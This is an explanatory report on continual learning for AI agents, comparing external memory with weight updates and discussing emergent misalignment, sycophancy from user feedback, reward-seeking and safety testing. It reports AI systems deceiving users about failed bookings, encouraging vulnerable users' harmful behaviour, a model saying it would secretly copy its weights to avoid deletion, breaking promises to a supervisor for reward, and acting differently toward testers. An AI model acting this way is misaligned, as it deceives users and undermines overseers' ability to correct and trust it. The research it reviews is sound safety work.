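Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted the agents' actions. With memory, the agents searched the library's code less, surveyed the laboratory less and almost stopped reading the apps' documentation. In one laboratory task, the agent had to measure a substance and put it in a box chosen by its temperature. With memory, the agent already had information about where to find things. It looked around an average of 1.88 times per attempt and succeeded all 16 times. After GRPO without memory, it looked around an average of 5.12 times and succeeded five times.

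Agents with memory also skipped steps they still needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first, even though an old record can show how the database is organised but not whether a new query works. On the last task of one run, none of the 16 attempts with memory ran a test query, while all 16 attempts after GRPO alone did.

Adding GRPO to memory restored much of the checking and kept the number of lookups low. Agents again ran queries before submitting them, and they more often repeated tests after editing code and read data back after changing it. We would expect this from the training signal, because records of quick successes encourage the model to be quick, while GRPO makes a shortcut less probable when it leads to failure. The teacher in SDPO usually reads a successful attempt, so it may pick up the same shortcuts. Mirtaheri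 and colleagues suggest that this could explain SDPO's poor results, but they did not test it.

The extra checks may not have caused the extra successes. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. With memory alone, the agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts. In one failure, it asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75. With memory and GRPO, it succeeded in all 16 attempts, but took a final look at the data in fewer than half of them. Reading back a payment request also wouldn't necessarily reveal a mistake in the division. On a database task, agents with memory and GRPO tested their query every time and succeeded in 2 of 16 attempts, while agents with memory and SDPO never tested it and succeeded six times.

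The researchers also removed either the memory or the adapter from trained agents and tested them again on tasks from their training. For one agent in the Python library, success was 43.8 per cent with both parts, 32.1 per cent with only the adapter and 23.6 per cent with only the memory. The complete agent did best in all eight comparisons. On tasks with apps and files, however, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model. GRPO had trained the adapter with old records available, and it apparently came to depend on them.

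### Learning to resist an attacker

Fallah and colleagues got the opposite result in June 2026, using the test in which one model must follow its instructions while another tries to persuade it to break them. The attacker had up to three tries in each scenario and used the outcome of each try to plan the next. Qwen3-8B followed its instructions in 54.3 per cent of scenarios when the attacker had one try and 27.2 per cent when it had three.

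After 100 scenarios, the agent with external memory kept to its rules 24.1 per cent of the time on scenarios already seen, slightly less often than the untrained model. On the same measure, SDPO reached 75.2 per cent, and two methods that used only rewards reached 43.9 and 49.0 per cent. Scenarios still ahead in the stream give a fairer comparison. On these, SDPO averaged 61.2 per cent, the reward methods about 37 per cent and external memory 28.3 per cent, so the methods that update weights still did better, but by a smaller margin.

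The system, CLaaS (continual learning as a service), works behind an ordinary chat interface. One graphics chip runs the model while another trains an adapter, and the system loads each new version of the adapter without stopping the service. A live conversation happens only once, so CLaaS can't make 16 attempts at the same task as GRPO does. Instead, it uses a replay buffer, a store of recent exchanges and their results, to learn more from each exchange. This differs from the replay described earlier, which rehearses old skills to prevent forgetting.

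Training begins when the buffer holds 32 examples, and each update uses 32 drawn at random. When the buffer reaches 512, new examples push out the oldest. An example also leaves after a set number of updates, because by then the model has changed too much since producing it. Until it leaves, the two reward methods correct for its age with a ratio:

ratio = probability of the output now ÷ probability when the model produced it

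If the model originally gave a successful output a probability of 0.30 and now gives it 0.36, the ratio is 1.2. Above that ratio, the example no longer raises the probability, so the model doesn't keep learning from the same success.

SDPO did much better when it could reuse examples for longer. It finished at 45.3 per cent when each example could be kept for only one update, and at 52.1, 68.4 and 75.2 per cent with limits of 5, 25 and 50 updates. So about 30 of the 48 points that SDPO gained over the untrained model depended on reuse.

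The memory in this experiment was much more limited than the one Mirtaheri and colleagues used. It held at most 20,000 tokens, and it stored the attacker's message, whether the defence had worked and the grading program's comments, but not the defender's own reply, so the agent couldn't see which replies had succeeded. In SDPO, the teacher saw the successful reply and feedback on the scenario it was scoring, whereas the agent with memory had to apply feedback from other scenarios with different rules.

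### Three users and two memory products

Wang and colleagues compared OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store information about users and retrieve it later. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first answer suited the simulated student, teaching assistant or teacher three times in a row.

| Arrangement | OpenClaw-RL | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|
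| Three users share one model | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Each user has a separate model | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The advantage of weight updates disappeared when each user had a separate model. Weight updates then took 19.2 sessions to learn the student's preference for plain formatting, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. They took 11.8 sessions to learn the teaching assistant's preference for longer comments, compared with 16.0 for Mem0. These are averages of five runs, so the differences between individual users may be partly due to chance.

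Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helped because the three preferences are related. It may also have helped because their system updates after every 16 samples, and three users produce 16 samples sooner than one does. Sharing was safe here because the preferences applied to different jobs (doing homework, grading it and commenting on it), so the model could choose the style based on the request. Two bookkeepers with conflicting rules for the same ticket would be a harder test.

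Mem0 and Cognee were surprisingly slow, needing about 15 sessions to reach three good answers in a row. A note that said "no bold type or numbered lists" should help from the second session onwards, so four or five sessions should be enough. Perhaps the memory systems wrote poor notes or failed to retrieve them, or perhaps the model, which had only 4 billion weights, didn't follow them. In any of these cases, the comparison is weak evidence of how weight updates would fare against a good note and a model that follows it.

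### New subjects and changed facts

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods and found that the best one depended on what was changing. They used Qwen3-8B for most tests and trained it in stages, with about 500 examples in each. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, do not change the weights. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well, and ACE maintains a written playbook by adding and deleting entries.

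One test covered tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only a version of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. Its teacher was the model from the previous stage, so training kept the model close to what it already knew.

GEPA's loss is different from catastrophic forgetting in a network. GEPA revised one set of instructions from stage to stage, and the biology revision replaced what had worked for finance. A developer could have saved the finance instructions in a file and loaded them for finance questions. Each subject also had its own answer format, and the tests gave no credit for a correct answer in the wrong one, so some of the lost points may have come from formatting.

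Another test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation caused a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Of the four methods that train all the weights, only GRPO improved on changed facts without getting worse on unchanged ones.

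Most of that damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test. Harrington and colleagues removed edits that had only changed a page's formatting, had a language model discard other trivial ones, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Unchanged facts then survived almost intact under most of the methods. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation taught the model nothing measurable about the changed facts, while GRPO and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. (The paper calls the second method SDPO, but it is not the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used on users' replies.)

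These gains are small, but the experiment's design may have limited them. For each stage, the paper lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation. If the two sets don't overlap, training on the 500 could hardly have taught the model the other 50. But GEPA chose its instructions by their scores on a validation set that contained changed facts. The test therefore doesn't show that weights are bad at storing new facts.

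The researchers also had models use companies' annual reports to predict whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. After training on successive years, self-distillation reached about 62 per cent accuracy on future years, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse. With 50 test reports per year, guessing has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so 62 per cent on a single year could easily be luck. GRPO may have got worse because share prices are a very noisy reward, and a method that reinforces whatever scored well will also reinforce lucky guesses. Human feedback could cause the same problem, since people's reactions are noisy too.

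### How a bad memory can hurt

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the design of the memory matters. The agent repaired small programs over 12 rounds, as types of bug appeared and disappeared. After each round, an editing model could propose a new 360-character written skill, and the software kept it only if tests showed it helped.

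With no updates, the agent's average score was 0.775. With one skill shared across all types of bug, it fell to 0.713. A rule about off-by-one errors helped the agent with those errors but interfered with its work on other types. When the software stored each skill under the type of bug it came from and loaded it only for that type, the score rose to 0.816. Both versions with memory used identical skills and identical decisions to accept them. In 27 further runs with the types of bug in random order, storing skills by type scored 0.063 higher than the single skill and 0.055 higher than no updates.

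Someone who had tested only the single skill would have concluded that external memory doesn't work. However, the benchmark labels each task with its type, so the software can always load the matching skill, while the bookkeeper's receipts have no such labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried choosing a skill by matching words in the task, and scored 0.026 lower than with the labels.

Mirtaheri and colleagues chose to replay full records partly because doing so could beat purpose-built memory systems on CL-Bench, another 2026 benchmark. Mem0 and Cognee may therefore be weaker baselines than a plain file of old conversations.

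### Benchmarks with frozen weights

Other benchmarks show what external memory can do without comparing it with weight updates. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory product made by their employer, The Memory Company. An agent handled 97 requests from bank customers, played by GPT-5.2, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It went through the same 97 requests four times in all.

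Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of conversations. That rose to 10.3 per cent when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0 per cent, or 2.6 times the baseline, when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections. Feedback that explained what to do helped much more than feedback that only reported success or failure, as it also did in training on users' replies.

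The improvement came from repeating the same requests. In the first pass, Mistral Large solved nine requests with memory and corrections and six without, which Tablan and colleagues treat as no real difference. By the fourth pass, it solved 23. Late in the first pass, the memory already contained rules from dozens of other requests, but they hardly helped. The researchers think this is because each request depends on its own rule. Mirtaheri and colleagues' main scores count only attempts made before the agent had practised the task, so their 20-point gain is better evidence that memory helps with new tasks.

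Tablan and colleagues also gave each model the other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0 per cent with its own. This confirms that a lesson stored as text can help a different model, but it doesn't test performance on new work, because the notes came from the same 97 requests.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tries to measure learning over longer professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in which later ones depend on earlier ones. One task begins with a comparison of two versions of a chip design and ends with a notice to customers about faults in chips they have already bought. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3 per cent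 of tasks.

The headline figure makes the agent look worse than it was, because every assignment after a failure also counts as failed. The best system passed 286 assignments and finished 28 tasks, so it failed once in each of the other 92:

286 ÷ (286 + 92) ≈ 76 per cent of the assignments it reached

Nor does the score show how much the agents learned. That requires a comparison with the same model working without its accumulated notes:

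gain from experience = success with experience − success of the same model without it

CL-Bench and Mirtaheri and colleagues both report this difference. The main result in *Continual Learning Exam* instead compares one submission per assignment with two, with feedback in between. The second submission raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 points, but much of that gain may have come from the agent correcting the same assignment rather than remembering the feedback later.

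### Why the results disagree

Neither model size nor stream length explains the conflict between the results of Fallah and colleagues and those of Mirtaheri and colleagues. Their models were similar in size, with 8 and 9 billion weights. Fallah and colleagues used a longer stream (100 scenarios rather than 21 to 44 tasks per environment), but SDPO already did very well on unseen scenarios after the first 20.

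The contents of the memory probably mattered more than its size, even though CLaaS had a smaller context limit. In the Python library experiment, the records of attempts were so long that by the end the window held only about six of the 21 earlier tasks, or about three if the software stopped adding records once the window was full. Memory still more than doubled the success rate, so a few complete examples were enough. CLaaS left out the successful answers, which were the most useful part.

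The experiments also differed in the kind of lesson to be learned. In the Python library or among the apps, much of what an agent needs is information, such as where a function is or which command moves a file. A record can state this exactly, and the agent can use it at once. The attacked model had already been given its rules and needed the habit of following them under pressure, so a note could add little. The behavioural traces fit this explanation, because memory supplied the information and GRPO restored the habit of checking. The bookkeeper example involves both kinds of lesson, since the rule about train tickets is information and always checking which client paid for a journey is a habit.

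This division doesn't explain every result. Memory also more than tripled success in the laboratory, where the agent had to learn procedures as well as locations. Wanting plain formatting is a preference about habits, yet models learned it faster with Mem0 than with separately trained weights. A good note can also ask for a habit, but no one tried giving the attacked model one carefully written paragraph on how to resist, or a few examples of successful defences. That would be a simple way to test how much of the gap came from the poor memory.

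The methods for updating the weights weren't equivalent either. SDPO was the best method in one study and slightly harmful in the other. In CLaaS, it learned from short conversations with feedback about rules and could use each exchange for up to 50 updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues made three SDPO updates per task, using attempts of up to 40 steps for which the feedback might be only the number of tests passed. They made eight GRPO updates per task, and warn that they compared complete procedures without equalizing computing power or experience.

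None of these experiments updated the weights of a frontier model. When Wang and colleagues tried their method on a larger model, with 32 billion weights, it needed 12.5 sessions to learn, compared with 10.3 for the smaller one. In the banking test, memory helped the stronger model more, by 14.9 points compared with 10.6. That comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that better models may make better use of their notes, in which case weight updates would have to help more to compete with memory.

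### What people would change

No person gave the agents feedback in any of these studies.

| Study | Other party in the task | Source of feedback or scores | Compares weights with memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | None | Tests and other programs | Yes |
| Fallah and colleagues | A model playing an attacker | A program | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | A model playing three users | The simulated users' replies, read by a judge model | Yes |
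| Harrington and colleagues | None | Mostly known answers | Yes |
| Tablan and colleagues | A model playing bank customers | A program with the correct actions | No |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | None | An AI grader with criteria written by experts | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Tests | No |

Grading programs are consistent, but their verdicts can differ from a person's. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a database task that every attempt failed because the grader required the rows in an order the request hadn't mentioned. A person would probably have accepted the answer. In a laboratory task about melting chocolate, one agent passed without ever heating the chocolate, because any temperature above −10 °C led to the right box. A person would probably have failed that agent.

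People also give far less feedback than these experiments provided. For GRPO, the agent made 32 attempts at every task, and a program graded each one. A bookkeeper would not grade 32 versions of the same month's receipts. The memory also benefited from those attempts, because it could keep a successful one even if the other 31 had failed. The feedback in CLaaS was closer to real use, but it still included a reliable verdict on every scenario.

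The largest gap in this research is how each method handles mistaken or unclear feedback. Li and colleagues found that only about half of the feedback from real users was fully usable, compared with 97 per cent of simulated feedback. Tablan and colleagues gave their agent only correct corrections and did not test how it would handle mistaken ones. Nobody has given the same wrong corrections to a memory and to an adapter and compared the damage, or measured how many later corrections each would need to recover. None of these experiments let a person correct the notes, either.

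## How agents would behave if lessons stayed in their weights

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can also send email, and it emails a client to ask for a missing receipt. The bookkeeper, who had meant to phone the client about it, replies, "Do not email clients without asking me." Software could store that sentence as a note and load it into later sessions, or a developer could use it to change the weights so that the assistant tends to ask first. Nobody has compared the two methods for a rule like this, so any account of how they would differ rests partly on experiments with other kinds of lessons.

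### A rule in a note and a rule in the weights

| | Stored note | Change in the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | In the next session that loads it | After an update, which needs many examples | Measured for facts and writing styles |
| How it extends to new cases | The model interprets the sentence each time | It depends on what the network treats as similar | Measured for facts, predicted for rules about conduct |
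| How it fails | The software doesn't load it, or the model ignores it | It fades, spreads too far or stays tied to familiar situations | Measured for facts, predicted for rules about conduct |
| What the user can see | The whole text | Only the assistant's behaviour | Follows from the design |

A note works almost at once, but training a lesson into the weights can take dozens of examples. O'Neill and colleagues needed 24 varied examples to teach a model one fact in a form it could use, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 50 exchanges with a simulated user to teach a writing style. The bookkeeper will probably give this correction only once, so another model would have to invent the remaining examples.

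The rule also doesn't mention text messages, former clients or replies that only confirm a meeting time. A model with the note in its context window can compare its wording with the case at hand. With self-distillation, the teacher has the complaint in its context and gives a lower probability to the command that sends the email and a higher one to a question for the bookkeeper. One episode doesn't show whether the problem was the client, the missing receipt or sending anything at all. After the update, the assistant might ask permission to email a colleague, or it might ask only about receipts.

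The 2026 study *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* suggests that a rule in the weights may need a cue to take effect, even though the model doesn't have to search for it. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a research consortium that declares advanced language models to be moral persons in 2027. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI caught taking money from its user's bitcoin wallet as pay for degrading work. The original model almost never sympathised with the AI, while the trained one did so in 38 per cent of its answers. The original model sympathised far more often than the trained one when its prompt included a summary of the invented report.

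The trained model seemed to bring up the report mainly when a cue pointed to it, such as the year 2027. This observation is informal, and the questions covered only one scenario, with another model judging the answers. But there are few direct comparisons of how a prompt and a weight update affect behavior, and in this one the prompt had the larger effect. An assistant that learned the email rule from messages about receipts might similarly fail to apply it when arranging a meeting.

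Some invented numbers show how the failures differ. Say that without the rule the assistant would send the email unasked in 60 per cent of cases. The software fails to load the note 2 per cent of the time, and when the note is there the assistant still sends the email in 3 per cent of cases:

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4 per cent

An update that cut the 60 per cent to 4 would do equally well on average. But in a session without the note, the assistant behaves as if nobody had corrected it, while the trained assistant would probably make its mistakes in situations unlike its training examples. If 4 per cent is too many, the bookkeeper needs an email program that holds messages to clients until someone approves them, because that safeguard doesn't depend on the model.

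The best argument for storing this rule in the weights is that following it takes a habit of checking. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, agents that reread old successes skipped checks they still needed, and weight updates restored many of those checks. But the habit could also wear off. If the bookkeeper later thanks the assistant for working quickly, each update may make the assistant a little less likely to ask, whereas the note would stay the same.

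The bookkeeper can open a note and see whether it reads "clients" or "everyone". To check a trained assistant, the bookkeeper would have to watch what it does. Asking it what its rule about email is wouldn't be enough, because a model can recite a lesson without applying it, as O'Neill and colleagues found with facts.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work produced it with wrong advice in many fields and with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. Even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest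 possible, is enough to produce it, so keeping a user's lessons in a small adapter doesn't prevent it.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

These experiments used datasets built by researchers, not feedback from users. One concern about continual learning is that users can also teach small bad practices. If the bookkeeper keeps approving emails that falsely tell suppliers a payment is on its way, an update meant to teach the assistant how to handle late payments might also make it more willing to mislead the bookkeeper. No experiment has tested this with real corrections.

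Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that such training strengthens a malicious character the model already had available, and others point to the intentions the examples imply or to the training process itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation and that a developer can predict it before training. They ran the original models on 822 prompts from a chatbot website and compared each prompt's internal state with the average for the harmful training data:

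distance = 1 − cosine similarity (prompt's internal state, average state for the training data)

After training, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. That figure comes from averaging answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and using the best-fitting layer of the network, so distance would predict a single answer less well. Still, the overlap in the two-weight model seems to occur in a large network too. When a model was instead told in its prompt to be evil, distance made no difference, which counts against the idea that the training simply switches on an evil character.

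The format of the training data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote datasets without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into program functions, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. The difference in format between the training data and the test questions therefore partly limits how far misalignment spreads in these experiments. An agent's lessons from its users would come in the same format as the rest of its work, so it would lose some of that protection.

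Ordinary corrections, such as a rule about asking before emailing, should be much safer than insecure code. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment. But other researchers have caused emergent misalignment with data that look innocent, including unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Learning people's tastes is one of the main uses developers have in mind for personal weights.

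Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Earlier work found, for example, that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations. So a developer who knew only how often an agent had misbehaved wouldn't know which kinds of misbehavior to look for.

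Facts can also spread to unexpected subjects. When an AI auditor interviewed the Qwen model that had learned about the 2027 report, the model called itself a moral person, although the report covered only 11 other systems. In one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. Yet it behaved much like the original model in five workplace scenarios where the researcher expected the lesson to matter, including some that involved a shutdown or a choice between a human's needs and an AI's. Each scenario had only about five conversations, so small changes would have gone unnoticed.

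Mistaken corrections might do wider damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to separate in a model's internal states. This result doesn't show how many more wrong answers users would get.

### Why good lessons often stay narrow

A developer might hope that good lessons would also spread this far. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, which reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

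The most efficient training data was very different from the test. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens of this data improved results on the test as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test cases, and the resulting model also behaved best in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

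The data came from models rather than from people's reactions, but the result suggests that it matters whether a correction includes its reason. "Do not email clients without asking me" describes only an action. "I talk to clients about money by phone, because they take it badly in writing" would also cover text messages, and would leave the assistant free to confirm a meeting by email. People often leave the reason out, and the model may guess it wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether adding reasons to users' corrections makes the lessons carry over better.

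Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference which kind of document the model had read. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning.

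The teams used different models and documents, which may explain the conflict. Kutasov and colleagues also report the versions that worked after much trial and error, while Lindsey describes alignment training in general. A stream of users' corrections isn't carefully designed, so Lindsey's description is probably the better guide to what a model would learn from it.

### When approval is the target

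Training on the bookkeeper's reactions rewards the assistant for pleasing the bookkeeper, who can react only to what they see. If the assistant emails a client without asking the bookkeeper, gets the missing receipt and reports only that it has arrived, the bookkeeper may well thank it more warmly than if it had interrupted with a question.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this kind of behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask users whether they really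 wanted to go to New York given the weather.

In another setting, people told the chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. At first all the simulated users liked encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. Then only 2 per cent did. With approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, the average rewards would be:

warn everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

encourage everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96

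encourage only the 2 per cent and warn the rest: 1.00

Treating the two groups differently gains only 0.04, but it scores highest if the conversation reveals which group each user belongs to. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent, and to give the others sensible advice.

The remedies were partly effective. Adding standard safety examples made little difference, even when they were 75 per cent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of their trips instead. Scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language often stayed the same. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

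These users were language models told what to like, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. But the 2 per cent result requires only that a few real people rate harmful answers highly, which is plausible. Williams and colleagues also expect separate adapters for individual users to make the problem worse. A shared model has to learn to distinguish vulnerable users from others, whereas an adapter for one vulnerable person is trained only on that person's ratings.

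Five months later, real users' ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI described a combination of changes, including a new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

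OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. The company first changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which it says removed much of the harm. Restoring the old weights took about another 24 hours. OpenAI also found that stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so an agent with notes and frozen weights can have the same problem. Afterwards, the company promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop a release, even when its metrics are good.

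GPT-4o flattered users in general, and there is no sign that it singled out vulnerable people as the simulated chatbot had. It also wasn't learning continually, because OpenAI collected the ratings and trained on them before the release. If an agent updated its weights every few hours, a mild drift towards flattery could grow with each update, because users who enjoyed it would rate the next version too. This is a prediction, but Cursor's training loop is already fast enough for it to happen, and its Composer agent learned to ask needless questions because its reward didn't penalize them.

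A model may also learn something more general than flattery, which is to find out what its grader wants and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and the user or developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Then both copies write code:

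grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader dislikes them

A copy that wrote comprehensions 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second would have a gap of 40 points. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, but it stayed close to zero in comparisons that left out the grader.

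The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finished tasks. This made little difference for the early version. As a check on the method, Højmark and colleagues also measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. The gap was 86 points for that model and 33 for the original.

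The graders in o3's training were not users, but in any system that learns from people's reactions, whatever turns those reactions into a reward plays the grader's role. If the same tendency developed there, the assistant might ask the bookkeeper before emailing clients only when asking usually affects its rating. As long as the bookkeeper paid attention, it would look exactly like an assistant that had understood the rule.

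Training can reduce some of these faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents refined their methods using scores on public benchmarks. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse on such benchmarks than before, so agents relying on those scores would have had little sign of the problem.

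### Copies that grow apart

Fewer than five AI models matter much today. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay with eight predictions, Patel says they resemble one another because they trained on roughly the same data. He expects that if models learned from their own work, their different experiences would produce really different minds. He compares the developer to a parent whose children go out, learn new things and sometimes fall for a crazy ideology. The parent can only hope to have given them enough common sense.

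Copies would certainly differ in style, and customers want some of that variation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

The best reply to Patel is that cost and new releases would limit how much the copies diverge. Because of the cost, most users would get an adapter rather than a private copy. Each new release would also return everyone to the same starting point unless the developer taught the old lessons again. Patel also expects developers to merge what the copies learn.

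This reply works well for skills and general knowledge but less well for conduct. A rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment, so a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Developers could at least monitor for such changes. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) describes a study of 300,000 real conversations that places each Claude model on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Anthropic used the scales to compare its own releases, but they could also measure how far a customer's copy had moved.

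### Customers, leaders and early releases

Patel predicts that companies will find it harder to switch models once the models learn from working with them. He can now begin a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but he compares leaving a model that has learned a company's ways to dismissing an employee with months of experience. He adds that laboratories might withhold their best models from companies that refuse to allow training on the companies' sessions.

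A customer could avoid much of this by keeping its own record of every correction and using it to train the next supplier's model. Tablan and colleagues found that written lessons can help a different model. The record would miss whatever the first model had learned from clicks and edits that only the supplier stored, so the lock-in depends on who keeps the data. This also applies to external memory, because a supplier that won't export a customer's notes makes switching harder.

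Patel also expects the leader to pull further ahead, because the best model attracts more users with harder work, and their feedback improves it. But feedback has diminishing returns. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so ten times as many users cut it only to about a third. Once a company has seen enough reactions to know that people dislike a certain kind of suggestion, more reactions add almost nothing. The leader would keep an advantage in rare and difficult tasks, where even a large company has few examples, and those tasks may be where most of the money is.

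More feedback also helps only if it measures the right thing, and the ratings OpenAI used in April 2025 helped make its model worse. GitHub did not use people's reactions as rewards, yet it cut unwanted code suggestions about as much as Cursor did. Neither case involved a frontier agent learning from months of professional work, which is what Patel has in mind, so these cases weaken his prediction but do not refute it.

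Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. He predicts that if deployment were the main way to learn, those would be four months of lost experience, and a rival with a worse model could catch up by releasing first.

A model in internal use is already deployed, to people who give it hard work and can tell when it fails. A laboratory can also keep collecting feedback on the model it has already released and use it to train the next one, though reactions to an older model's outputs are less useful. But staff can't give the model the variety of work that outside users would. Releasing a model early can backfire, as OpenAI's withdrawn update did, though competition would still push laboratories to release early.

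## Testing, securing and undoing changes in a model that keeps learning

A safety test covers one checkpoint of a model. That is enough for a frozen model, because users get the same weights that testers examined. If the model keeps learning, a test report from January may describe weights that nobody is using by June. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrated this in January 2026 with an imaginary programming assistant that refuses to write malware, passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months.

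A model that keeps learning could get better at exploiting software flaws as security researchers discuss them with it for good reasons. Its refusals could weaken, because people who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, and a model that learns from their satisfaction will refuse less. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more carefully with testers than with everyone else. All three changes could happen without an attacker, but they are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how quickly a real test result goes out of date. Weaker refusals are the most plausible of the three, because safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else and new training tends to damage what is already there.

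### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, and rejects any that scores more than 0.1 points below the one before it. That looks strict, but the permitted losses add up:

100 releases × 0.1 points = 10 points

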